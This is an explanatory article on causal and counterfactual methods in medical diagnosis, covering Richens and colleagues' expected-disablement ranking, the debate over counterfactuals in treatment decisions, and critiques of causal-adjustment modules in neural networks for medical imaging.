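A causal graph with equations can help explain a patient's symptoms as well as choose a treatment. Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by posterior probability, the chance that the patient has each disease given the symptoms and medical history. Richens and colleagues argue that this can put the wrong disease first. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart.

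They propose ranking diseases by a counterfactual quantity instead, the number of the patient's symptoms that would vanish if someone cured the disease.

### Three requirements and two scores

Richens and colleagues set three requirements for a diagnostic score:

1. A disease's score is proportional to its posterior probability.
2. A disease that cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms scores zero.
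3. A disease that explains more of the symptoms scores higher.

Posterior probability meets only the first requirement. It can be high for a disease that merely shares a cause with the symptoms.

They prove that two scores meet all three requirements. Expected disablement is the number of present symptoms expected to disappear if doctors cured a given disease and nothing else. Expected sufficiency is the number expected to remain if doctors removed every other possible cause.

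### Noisy-OR disease models

Calculating either score requires equations. Richens and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of each variable for every combination of values of its direct causes. Their network has three layers of yes-or-no variables, with arrows from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms.

Such models have a long history. In 1986, Miller and colleagues published a status report on INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine, and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Shwe and colleagues turned the two programs' knowledge base into a probabilistic model in 1991, and Heckerman and colleagues described PATHFINDER, a system for lymph-node diseases, in 1992. According to Richens and colleagues, many early systems amounted to noisy-OR networks with only diseases and symptoms. The newer layer of risk factors accounts for diseases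 that tend to occur together because they share a cause.

In a noisy-OR model, each disease that a patient has gets its own chance to produce the symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one of them succeeds. Let λ be the probability that a disease fails to produce it. A "leak" term covers causes outside the model. Then

P(no symptom | diseases) = λ(leak) × the product of λ over the diseases present

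With this model, a symptom with twenty possible diseases needs 21 numbers, whereas a table covering every combination of diseases would need more than a million. The model assumes that diseases never cancel each other's effects and that one disease's failure to produce a symptom is independent of another's. Richens and colleagues expect real diseases to interact but regard the assumption as a good approximation.

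### An example with one symptom

Suppose 60% of a group of patients have emphysema, which causes a symptom in 2% of those who have it. Angina affects 10% of the group and causes the symptom in 60% of those patients. Other causes produce it in 5% of all patients. The conditions occur independently.

Among 10,000 such patients, 1,177 have the symptom. Of these, 749 have emphysema and 625 have angina, and some have both. Emphysema therefore ranks first by posterior probability.

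Curing angina would remove the symptom only if angina alone had produced it. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.988 × 0.95 = 0.0563, or 563 patients. The same calculation for emphysema gives 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.0107, or 107 patients. Dividing each patient count by 1,177 gives the expected disablement for that disease.

| Score | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.64 | 0.53 |
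| Expected disablement | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Expected sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The symptom raises the probability of emphysema only from 0.60 to 0.64, so emphysema ranks first mainly because it was already common. If a patient with the symptom has angina, curing the angina would have a 90% chance of removing the symptom, compared with 14% for emphysema. Multiplying each disease's posterior probability by this chance gives its expected disablement, so "proportional" in the first requirement allows a different multiple for each disease.

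### The twin network

The usual three-step method for counterfactuals begins by updating the probabilities of the noise terms, which is impractical in a model with hundreds of diseases. A twin network, a technique that Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, avoids that step. To find the expected disablement of angina:

1. Make two copies of the graph, one for the actual patient and one for the same patient without angina. The copies share their noise terms, so chance events are the same in both.
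2. In the second copy, set angina to absent and delete the arrows into it.
3. Merge variables that must have the same value in both copies. These are the risk factors, the other diseases and any symptoms that angina cannot cause.
4. Enter the patient's findings in the first copy, and use ordinary probability to work out the symptoms in the second.

In a noisy-OR model, this leads to a formula that differs from the one for posterior probability only in a weight τ. Let Z run over every subset of the patient's symptoms, including the empty one. Then

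score = Σz (−1)^|Z| × P(disease present, Z absent, other findings absent | risk factors) × τ(Z) / P(findings | risk factors)

Here |Z| is the number of symptoms in Z, and "other findings" are symptoms the patient is known not to have. Setting τ to 1 gives the posterior. For expected disablement, τ is the sum of 1 − 1/λ over the symptoms in Z. For expected sufficiency, τ is the sum of 1 − λ over the patient's remaining symptoms.

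One symptom gives only two subsets. For angina, the posterior is (0.1 − 0.0375) / 0.1177 = 0.53, where 0.0375 is the probability of having angina but not the symptom. The expected disablement is 0.0375 × (1/0.4 − 1) / 0.1177 = 0.48. Each further symptom doubles the number of terms, whichever score the program calculates.

### The test against 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the rankings on 1,671 clinical vignettes, written descriptions of invented patients. A doctor wrote each vignette, and several other doctors checked that it was realistic. A team of doctors and epidemiologists had set the disease model's probabilities using population data, medical sources and expert judgment.

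Both rankings used this same disease model, with the same data and probabilities, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from the calculation. Developers could therefore add the counterfactual ranking to an existing noisy-OR system without retraining it.

The two rankings put the true disease in the same position in 1,228 cases. The counterfactual ranking placed it higher in 412 cases and lower in 31, and the true disease's average position improved from 3.81 to 3.16. The top choice was right only 2.5% more often, but with lists of more than five diseases, the counterfactual ranking missed the true disease about 30% less often.

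The share of cases that improved was larger for rarer diseases:

| True disease | Cases | Counterfactual ranking better | Counterfactual ranking worse | Average position, associative → counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 413 | 80 (19.4%) | 7 | 2.71 → 2.32 |
| Uncommon | 546 | 135 (24.7%) | 9 | 3.72 → 3.01 |
| Rare | 353 | 103 (29.2%) | 9 | 4.35 → 3.72 |
| Very rare | 210 | 69 (32.9%) | 4 | 5.45 → 4.38 |

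The emphysema example suggests why. A common disease can rank high on posterior probability even if it explains few of the patient's symptoms. Ranking by expected disablement moves it down, so a rarer disease that explains more of them can rank higher.

The program was compared with 44 doctors, who each diagnosed at least 50 cases and an average of 159. The doctors could list any number of diseases for each case, and listed 2.58 on average. For each case, the program returned a list as long as the doctor's, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true disease. The doctors also saw case notes that the program did not use.

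| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Posterior probability | 72.52% |
| Expected disablement | 77.22% |
| Expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

Expected sufficiency matched or beat 33 of the 44 doctors, 20 of them by a statistically significant margin. Twelve doctors matched or beat it, four of them significantly. The doctors tended to do better on easier cases and the program on harder ones. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, that a doctor and the program together might do better than either alone.

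### What the written cases leave open

Richens and colleagues chose written cases because hospital records contain misdiagnoses, so the true disease is uncertain. But doctors write a case by starting from a disease and describing how it typically looks, and the doctors who set the model's probabilities drew on much the same medical knowledge. Real patients forget symptoms, have several diseases at once and fall ill in unusual ways. The test therefore provides little evidence of the program's accuracy in a clinic, and no evidence about whether using it would benefit patients.

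The scoring also favours causal explanations. The only correct answer for each case is the disease its author had in mind. If the author was describing angina in an elderly smoker, emphysema counts as wrong even though such a patient would probably have it too. A program could therefore lose points even if it estimated every disease's probability perfectly.

The test compared the counterfactual ranking only with ranking by posterior probability. It did not include a simple alternative, which is to rank diseases by how much the findings raise their probability. In the example, the symptom raises the probability of angina from 0.10 to 0.53 and that of emphysema from 0.60 to 0.64, so this method would also put angina first, without counterfactuals. But this method can violate the second requirement when a disease and a symptom share an unrecorded risk factor. The results don't show how much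 of the gain in accuracy came from such cases.

For some decisions, whether the patient has a disease matters more than whether it caused the symptoms. A doctor about to prescribe a drug that is dangerous in emphysema needs the 64% probability that the patient has it, not the 9%. The same is true for a doctor deciding whether to isolate someone with a possible infection. A small tumour that has caused no symptoms would have an expected disablement of zero, but it may be the most important thing to find.

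Errors in the graph also affect the two rankings differently. If the graph has no arrow from a disease to any of the patient's symptoms, the disease's counterfactual score is zero, however common the disease is. Its posterior probability could still be high enough to keep it on the list.

### How much depends on the equations

Even perfect data on who has which diseases and symptoms would not determine the expected disablement. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) derives the range of answers that such data allow, assuming no hidden factor influences two variables. The bounds apply to a patient whose variables are all recorded. Averaging them over the possible combinations of emphysema and angina gives an expected disablement of 0.09 to 0.51 for emphysema and 0.48 to 0.53 for angina. Some SCMs that fit the data perfectly therefore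 rank emphysema first.

In the example, among people without angina, 5.0% of those without emphysema have the symptom, compared with 6.9% of those with it. The noisy-OR equations imply that 5.0% would have the symptom with or without emphysema, and that emphysema causes it in another 1.9%. In a rival model, the 6.9% are entirely different people from the 5.0%, so emphysema causes the symptom in all of the 6.9% and prevents it in all of the 5.0%.

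A doctor would find this hard to believe, and it is ruled out if we assume monotonicity, which here means that no disease ever prevents a symptom. Zhou and Sun show that monotonicity is enough to determine the answer when the variables are yes-or-no. In the example, this gives the noisy-OR answer of 0.09 for emphysema and 0.48 for angina. The other noisy-OR assumptions then matter only for getting the probabilities right. If variables have more levels, such as stages of a disease, monotonicity may only narrow the range of possible answers. In one of Zhou and Sun's examples, the range narrowed from 0.200–1.000 to 0.200–0.452.

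Expected sufficiency depends more on the equations. It involves switching off the causes outside the model, which can be done separately only because the noisy-OR equations represent those causes separately. It also fails when a symptom requires two diseases at once, because neither can produce it alone and both score zero. Richens and colleagues recommend expected disablement for such cases because curing either disease would remove the symptom.

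*Probability of Root Cause* (2026) proposes a related score for finding where a chain of causes began. It also relies on monotonicity, for example, that curing some of a patient's diseases will not make the symptoms worse. This can fail when, for instance, internal bleeding lowers a patient's blood pressure, because stopping the bleeding can bring back high blood pressure that it had masked. A noisy-OR model could not represent this effect.

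### Do treatment decisions need counterfactuals?

Finding the cause of a symptom and choosing a treatment are different tasks, and statisticians disagree about whether choosing a treatment requires counterfactuals. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) defend the traditional approach, statistical decision theory. With this approach, a doctor estimates how likely each outcome is under each treatment for similar patients, decides how good or bad each outcome would be, and picks the treatment with the best expected result. All the probabilities are interventional, so they can be estimated from a randomized trial. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual alternative "dangerously misguided".

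The dispute is narrower than this language suggests. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) says Dawid's framework is compatible with causal graphs in many respects. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* finds that an ordinary influence diagram, a graph that includes decisions as well as chance events, is adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactual reasoning, which requires duplicating some of the diagram's variables, much as in a twin network.

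Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, argue that counterfactuals can reveal dangers that a trial conceals. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease that has the same effect on men and women in a randomized trial. A survey then records what happens when patients choose for themselves. Per 1,000 people of each sex, the results are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: would survive if all took the drug | 490 | 489 |
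| Trial: would survive if none took it | 210 | 210 |
| Survey: survivors among the 700 who chose the drug | 490 | 189 |
| Survey: survivors among the 300 who avoided it | 210 | 210 |

If all 1,000 men took the drug, 490 would survive. All 490 are men who chose the drug, so every man who avoided it would have died on it. That includes 210 who survived without it, so the drug would kill 21% of men. If none of the men took the drug, 210 would survive. All 210 are men who avoided it, so every man who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore saved the 490 who chose it and lived, or 49% of men.

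Among women, only 189 of those who chose the drug lived, so the trial's 489 survivors must include all 300 who avoided it. The drug therefore kills no women and saves 27.9% of them. Based on the trial alone, the share of men killed by the drug could have been anywhere from zero to 21%.

This argument works because patients' choices in the survey were related to how they would respond, so the survey doesn't need to be free of confounding. It assumes that the trial and survey cover the same population and that a patient responds the same way whether or not they chose the treatment. Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that give exact answers, whereas most data would give a range.

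They conclude that a man might reasonably hesitate to take the drug, and that researchers should look for a marker that identifies the men it would kill. If doctors could then withhold the drug from those men, 70% of men would survive.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) makes a similar point about a patient, Mr. B, who has survived a disease without taking a drug and wonders whether to start. Both his past choice and his survival are evidence about his risk. In Mueller and Pearl's data, a man like him would be one of the 210 whom the drug would have killed.

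*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that Mueller and Pearl let only the counterfactual analysis use the survey, although an interventional analysis can use it too. Among men who would avoid the drug if left to choose, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. These are ordinary survival rates under two treatments, and they show that the drug is dangerous for these men without any claim about what both treatments would do to the same man. *Rejoinder* also reports that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

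The approaches can still recommend different treatments if a doctor gives extra weight to harm. Suppose a doctor considers a death caused by the drug three times as bad as a death the drug could have prevented. For men, 3 × 21 exceeds 49, so the doctor would withhold the drug from all of them, and 21% would survive instead of 49%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that, when the outcome is death, the best policy by a counterfactual standard will generally lead to more deaths.

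Avoiding harm can also lead to a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1/6) | Infection stays latent (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Infection resistant to strong drugs (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
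| Weak antibiotics | Infection resistant to weak drugs (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

Sawant and Stensrud rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without them. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them compared with no treatment, and so are weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched whenever the new treatment was at least as likely to help as to harm could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. This cannot happen under expected utility, the standard Sawant and Stensrud prefer.

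Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, argue that giving extra weight to harm is coherent. They show that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they cover what would happen to a patient under every option, but can violate them if they cover only what actually happens. Comparing options two at a time can produce a circular ranking, but another ranking method never does.

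A doctor may be unable to apply even coherent preferences. Using the three-to-one weighting, for example, requires knowing how many people the drug kills, and a trial usually gives only a range for that number. Koch and colleagues report that only "additive" preferences, a restricted class, avoid this problem in general.

In the angina example, a doctor deciding on a treatment needs to know how often it relieves the symptom in patients like this one, which a trial can measure directly. Expected disablement is more useful for working out what caused the symptom or which disease to test for next.

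### Language models and edited cases

Newer diagnostic systems often use a language model instead of an explicit disease model. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several copies of a language model act as specialists and discuss a case. The system removes or changes a finding, such as a fever, and measures how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis shifts. Another copy then makes the final diagnosis.

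You et al. call these edits counterfactual, but the edits change the evidence and do not change the disease. In the example with one symptom, removing the symptom would lower the probability of angina from 0.53 to 0.04 and of emphysema from 0.64 to 0.60. The larger drop picks out angina, but the method measures how a model's output responds to its input. A finding that only shares a cause with a disease could therefore also shift the probability the model assigns to that disease.

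The method had the highest average accuracy with each of the seven language models tested. The gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting ranged from 2.2% for one small medical model to 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker to begin with. Two doctors also judged the method's reasoning more coherent, with fewer factual errors, though both were among the paper's authors.

With GPT-5-mini, the best of the seven, accuracy was 93.6% on emergency patients with common abdominal conditions, 26.7% on a broader set of emergency cases, and 66.0% on published case reports, which include many rare diseases. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones were available by late 2026, so these figures probably understate what AI could do by then. They are also not comparable with the 77.26% from Richens and colleagues, who used different cases and counted a diagnosis as correct if the true disease appeared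 anywhere on a list.

The 26.7% may reflect the labels as much as the model. Some recorded diagnoses in that set are as vague as "fever, unspecified fever cause", so a model that named a specific disease could be marked wrong. MedGemma, a much smaller model, also reached 26.7% without any edited cases when given five worked examples that showed how broad the answers should be.

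## Causal adjustment inside neural networks, tested on benchmarks

Some researchers edit a patient's findings to see how a finished model responds. Others try to build causal adjustment into the model itself, usually in the same way. They draw a graph in which a confounder affects both the input and the answer, cite back-door or front-door adjustment to remove the confounder's influence, and approximate the adjustment formula with a trainable module in a neural network. They then test the network on a benchmark, a public set of questions with known answers.

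### The recipe

*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to everyday photographs. Photographs of toilets often contain sinks and rarely contain people, so a network trained on which objects appear together may learn more about sinks than about toilets. Let X be one object in a photograph, Y another, and z a third that might confound the two. Back-door adjustment weights each z by P(z) instead of P(z | X), so chairs and handbags count as often as they occur in photographs generally, rather than as often as they occur with toilets. In a collection of labelled photographs, this adjustment raised the probability of a person given a toilet.

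A network cannot sum over everything that might confound the relationship between two objects, so Wang and colleagues used a confounder dictionary, a fixed list with one entry for each of 80 object types. Each entry is the average of the features (the numbers a network computes from an image) for that type. The researchers acknowledged that things missing from the dictionary, such as colour and setting, could also be confounders.

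### Dual Causal Inference, step by step

In medical visual question answering, a model receives a scan and a question about it, such as where a collapsed lung is. Models can score well by learning which answers usually go with which wording, without using the scan much. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Dual Causal Inference*, 2026) try to prevent this with back-door adjustment for confounders they consider observable and a learned instrumental variable for hidden ones. In their graph, imaging protocols affect the scan and the answer, phrasing habits affect the question and the answer, and a hidden factor affects the answer and the features that combine scan and question.

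1. **Write down the formula.** With V for the scan, Q for the question and A for the answer, it is P(A | do(V, Q)) ≈ Σ P(A | V, Q, c, c′) P(c) P(c′), summed over visual confounders c and textual confounders c′. It assumes that the two kinds of confounder are independent.
2. **Build the dictionaries.** The visual one has 64 entries, which the program makes by clustering features from regions of the training images and then updates during training. The textual one holds frequent medical terms, such as organs and symptoms. Xu and colleagues join the two because visual and textual patterns are entangled, which is hard to square with the independence assumed in step 1.
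3. **Weight the entries.** The network compares the scan's features with every entry and gives closer matches more weight, a mechanism called attention. The weighted average serves as the "expected" visual confounder. The network does the same for the question.
4. **Move the average inside the softmax.** The softmax is the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The exact formula would run the network once for every combination of confounders and average the resulting probabilities. The program averages the confounders first and runs the network once.
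5. **Learn an instrument.** Another module encodes the scan and question and splits the result into two parts, an "instrument" I and a "hidden confounder" C. Training pushes I to carry much information about the combined features but little about C or the answer. A small network then rebuilds the features from I alone, and the model answers from those.

The shortcut in step 4, averaging the scores before the softmax instead of the probabilities after it, can cause a small or a large error. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 under one confounder value and 0.3 under another, equally common one. The correct average is 0.55, and the shortcut gives 0.57. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.3, the correct average is 0.645, but the shortcut gives 0.87. Wang and colleagues made their scores a linear function of the confounder features, so averaging the features gave the same result as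 averaging the scores. Xu and colleagues write the step for any network function, and when that function is nonlinear, averaging the features only approximates averaging the scores.

### The scores

Xu and colleagues tested the model on two sets of radiology questions, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and on PathVQA, which uses pathology images. VQA-RAD is small, with 3,515 questions about 315 images. The results are percentages of correct answers.

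| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither causal module | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Back-door module only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Instrument module only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Both modules | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |
| Random dictionary | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |
| Best earlier method | 79.4 | 85.1 | 65.1 |

Both modules helped on all three benchmarks. With a dictionary of random numbers, accuracy fell to about the level of the model without either module, so the dictionary's contents matter, but this does not show that they are confounders. A dictionary of useful medical features could also improve a network's answers by giving it more to compare a scan with. Comparing the module with an equally large one that makes no attempt at adjustment could separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

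SLAKE-CP is a harder test of the causal claim. It re-splits the SLAKE questions so that the frequency of each answer differs between training and test data. A model that relies on which answer is usually correct for similar training questions should do badly. Xu and colleagues' model got 52.9% right, compared with 49.2% for the best earlier method, DeCoCT, which trains on altered examples to reduce dependence on wording.

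The lead of 3.7 points is the same as on ordinary SLAKE, where the two models scored 88.6% and 84.9%, so changing the answer frequencies lowered both scores by 35.7 points. M3AE, a model pretrained to reconstruct missing parts of images and text, has no causal module and lost 37.9 points. An older model, MEVF+BAN, lost 49.5. The new model is more accurate than its rivals on both versions, but it is hardly more robust to the change than M3AE. Xu and colleagues did not test their model on SLAKE-CP without its causal modules, so nobody can tell how much of its 52.9% came from them.

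### Borrowing features from other X-rays

An earlier model for chest X-rays does the averaging differently. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, wanted a network to ignore distractions such as letters printed on the film and medical devices. Their network uses attention to split each image into "causal" and "confounding" features. It then adds the confounding features of a randomly chosen X-ray to the causal features of the one it is classifying, and training penalizes wrong diagnoses. Because the choice is random, the added features do not depend on the patient's own scan, so they come closer than attention weights to meeting the requirements of the back-door formula.

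Deciding which features are confounders is difficult. With no labels marking a letter or a tube as a distraction, training pushes the predictions from the confounding features towards equal scores for every disease. But a real confounder would predict the disease. If doctors put chest tubes into patients with collapsed lungs, a tube is a strong clue to a collapsed lung, so features that carry no information about the diagnosis would exclude the tube.

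On a dataset of 112,120 X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, the model's average AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.850 for the best earlier method. The 95% confidence interval, 0.849 to 0.864, includes the earlier result. The new model did better on most conditions but worse on lung nodules (0.76 against 0.79) and thickening of the lung's lining (0.77 against 0.81). In Nie and colleagues' comparison, adding the causal module to the improved feature extractor raised the average from 0.824 to 0.857. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so printed letters and tubes presumably go with the same diseases in both, and a network that relied on those shortcuts would lose little accuracy.

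### Front-door modules

In the study of Berlin's stroke ambulances, the front-door mediator was time to treatment, a measurable quantity. In a neural network, the mediator is usually another list of numbers that the network learns.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction*, built such a network to sort people into three groups: healthy, mildly impaired, and ill with Alzheimer's disease. It uses brain scans and a language model's summary of each person's clinical records. One module combines the scan and text features into a mediator. In their graph, the mediator is an effect of the network's combined features, which are the treatment, but the program computes both from the same scan and text. These shared inputs open a back-door path between the treatment and the mediator, which the front-door formula does not allow.

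The formula also contains an average over everyone's inputs, Σx′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′). Jin and colleagues replace this average with attention between the mediator and the combined features. This produces a weighted mixture of features rather than the probability of a diagnosis, and the published equation appears to use only the features of the person being diagnosed.

On data from the American NACC database, Jin and colleagues' model reached 72.2% accuracy without the mediator and front-door modules and 75.7% with them. The test group had about 240 people, so the gain amounts to roughly eight more correct diagnoses. The best earlier method scored 67.6%, so the model achieved more than half of its improvement over that method without the causal modules. The comparison also favours the new model because it was trained on NACC data, whereas the earlier methods were trained on other data and only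 tested on NACC.

The baseline may be high partly because of the text. Jin and colleagues removed diagnostic data that might reveal the label, but their sample summary still includes scores from two standard tests of cognitive impairment. Clinicians use such scores to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, so the network can partly reproduce their reasoning. Jin and colleagues also name age as a confounder, yet they found that the trained model used it as a critical sign of whether someone was healthy. A good diagnostic model should probably use age, since it is useful evidence about Alzheimer's disease. But if the module had averaged over age as a confounder, the patient's own age would not have affected the result.

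*CausalMixNet* (2025) describes a front-door network for medical images. One part of the network learns the mediator by ranking partly masked images, and another mixes patches of features to approximate the averages in the front-door formula. The network beat its closest competitor by 3% on average, both on data like its training data and on data from other sources. The paper also reports stable performance in tests with added noise and with bias in gender and other attributes. These tests are more informative than ordinary accuracy because they vary the kind of pattern that the adjustment should make harmless, but they still measure robustness, which a network can gain without a valid mediator.

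### Weights that depend on the patient

In back-door adjustment, the weight P(c) is the same for every patient, but the attention weights in Xu and colleagues' model depend on the patient's scan and the question. Xu and colleagues call these weights a learnable estimate of P(c), but no part of the training makes the two equal. This problem follows from the paper's equations, though the paper does not discuss it.

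Suppose half of all X-rays in a dataset, but 90% of those with a certain appearance, come from intensive care. Among X-rays with that appearance, the right answer to "Is there pneumonia?" is yes for 80% of intensive-care patients and 30% of the others.

- **Back-door adjustment:** 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55
- **Weights that follow the scan:** 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

The second figure is P(yes | scan), the unadjusted probability that the module was supposed to replace. The attention weights may not end up at exactly 0.9 and 0.1, but training for accuracy still pushes the model's output towards 0.75, because 75% of the training scans with this appearance have the answer yes. This holds regardless of what the researchers call the model's parts.

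Correcting the weights alone would not repair the module. If the weights were always P(c), the average of the dictionary would be the same list of numbers for every patient. Joining that list to the patient's features, as the program does, would only add a constant, which ordinary networks can learn anyway. The module would still lack P(answer | scan, c). Estimating it requires knowing which training scans came from intensive care, and the dictionary does not record this.

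Researchers who use the recipe have noticed parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues kept P(z) as an explicit factor in their formula. They also advised against adding their features early to models with self-attention, which weighs the parts of an input against one another, because self-attention "essentially and implicitly applies P(Y|X)". *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026), which applies the recipe to judging people's personalities, says that estimating the required distributions directly is infeasible because the features have too many dimensions, so it uses attention instead.

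*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) argues that attention can simulate back-door adjustment if a filter keeps the main directions in the attention map as causal signals and suppresses the rest as spurious. But the filter ranks patterns by strength, and the strongest pattern in a dataset can be a shortcut. If most X-rays of very sick patients carried a mark from the intensive-care machine, the filter might keep the mark and discard a faint sign of disease.

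Whether to adjust depends on where the model will be used. At a hospital with the same mix of patients, 75% of people with such scans have pneumonia, and a doctor should want the model to report that. The adjusted figure of 0.55 would be right at a hospital where half the patients are in intensive care and the scan's appearance is unrelated to the ward.

### An instrument that should not predict the answer

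An instrumental variable affects the outcome through the treatment, so if the treatment works, the instrument and the outcome should be associated. The painkiller estimate, for example, would have been zero if doctors' preferences had been unrelated to complications.

Xu and colleagues correctly state that the instrument must be independent of the answer once the combined features and the hidden confounder are held fixed. But their training penalty holds neither fixed, so it penalizes all information that the instrument carries about the answer, including information that passes through the features as it should. The paper does not mention this mismatch.

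The model answers from features rebuilt from the instrument alone, so if the penalty fully succeeded, the model could only guess. But the penalty has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for answering correctly. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on the three benchmarks. Mild limits on what a network can store often help it avoid memorizing its training data, which would explain a small benefit even if the instrument were invalid.

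The instrument's independence from hidden confounders is no better supported. The program calculates both I and C from the same scan and question. Training can make I nearly independent of C, but C is only the network's estimate of what the hidden confounder might be. If a patient's frailty affects how the scan looks, it may affect I as well, and a low penalty would not reveal this. A doctor's preference is a plausible instrument because it comes from outside the patient, whereas I is calculated partly from the patient's own scan.

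### What do(image) means

P(A | do(V, Q)) is the probability of an answer A if someone sets the scan V and the question Q by intervention. Its meaning depends on whether "answer" refers to the disease, the recorded label or the model's output.

| Meaning of "answer" | What changing the scan does | Consequence for do(scan) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Nothing | The probability is the same for every scan |
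| Label | A person reading the scan may record something else | The probability may differ from ordinary prediction |
| Output | The model computes a new output | The result is what the model gives for that scan |

Replacing a patient's X-ray with a different one does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, then P(disease | do(image)) = P(disease) = 10%, whatever the image shows. A network that computed this quantity perfectly would give every patient the same probability and would be useless for diagnosis, which requires the association P(disease | image). Xu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the third rule of the do-calculus.

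The idea that the class causes the image is old in machine learning. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) uses the example of someone who intends to write a 7 and so produces an image of a 7. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) makes the same point about photographs. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also describes the opposite view, in which the image causes the label.

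Both views can be right because they concern different variables, as the image-editing test showed for biopsies and visual labels. Medical labels can also come from other sources. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) mentions PCR tests, which detect a pathogen that also causes what appears on the scan, so neither the scan nor the label causes the other. The paper also notes that intervening on an observed label differs from intervening on the truth.

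If the answer is a label that someone assigned after looking at the image, do(image) has a sensible meaning. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, analyse this case with photographs of birds. In their graph, the image affects the label, and an unobserved concept, such as what a waterbird is, affects both. They suppose that in a new setting waterbirds start to appear against land instead of water, while people go on labelling birds in the same way. They prove three things:

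- The ordinary prediction P(label | image) changes between the settings.
- The causal quantity P(label | do(image)) stays the same.
- Images and labels alone are not enough to calculate it.

The last result applies to any network that learns only from images and labels, whatever its attention design. Mao and colleagues therefore add assumptions. The image must divide into parts that the labeller uses and lower-level parts that may be confounded with the label. The network's summary of an image must keep all the parts that the labeller uses. When the network receives the summary of one image together with a second image, its output must match the labeller's response to the used parts of the first and the lower-level parts of the second. Under these assumptions, averaging the network's outputs over many second images gives P(label | do(image)). The method improved accuracy by up to 25% on birds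 with switched backgrounds and by up to 8% on sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. The assumptions are explicit, but it is hard to check whether they hold for a given network.

That analysis suits benchmark questions such as which organ a scan shows, but it does not make predicting a biopsy result an intervention on the scan.

Some causal graphs for neural networks use the model's output instead of the label. Nie and colleagues define Y as the prediction. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) draws an arrow from a photograph's background to its label because a model inevitably uses the background. Such an arrow describes the model's behavior rather than how labels or diseases arise. A trained model computes its output from the input alone, so nothing confounds the two, and P(output | do(image)) equals P(output |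 image). To find out how a printed letter affects the output, a researcher can erase the letter and run the model again.

### Adjusting away the evidence

Even where adjustment makes sense, adjusting for the wrong thing removes useful information. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* shows how this happens when researchers sort training images by background and teach a network to rely only on patterns that hold for every background. In principle, this requires overlap, meaning images of every kind of object against every background. Some combinations, such as fish in the sky, can't be photographed, so researchers work around the requirement by merging backgrounds into larger groups.

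The merged groups differ in more than background. In one example, all the birds in the group with sky have their wings spread, so a network trained to ignore whatever distinguishes the groups learns to ignore wings as well as sky. Wings are a mediator in this graph, because the image leads to the label partly through them. Correct adjustment averages over backgrounds and leaves P(wings | image) unchanged. With the merged groups, the calculation uses P(wings | image, background) instead, which cuts the path through wings that the network should use.

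The proposed remedy is a network with two complementary kinds of attention, one for causal features and one for background. It repeatedly regroups the training images so that what the background attention learns from one group does not hold in the others. The resulting groups are finer than people could label by hand. The network improved accuracy on images with unfamiliar backgrounds. As with the chest X-ray model, the network determines what counts as background.

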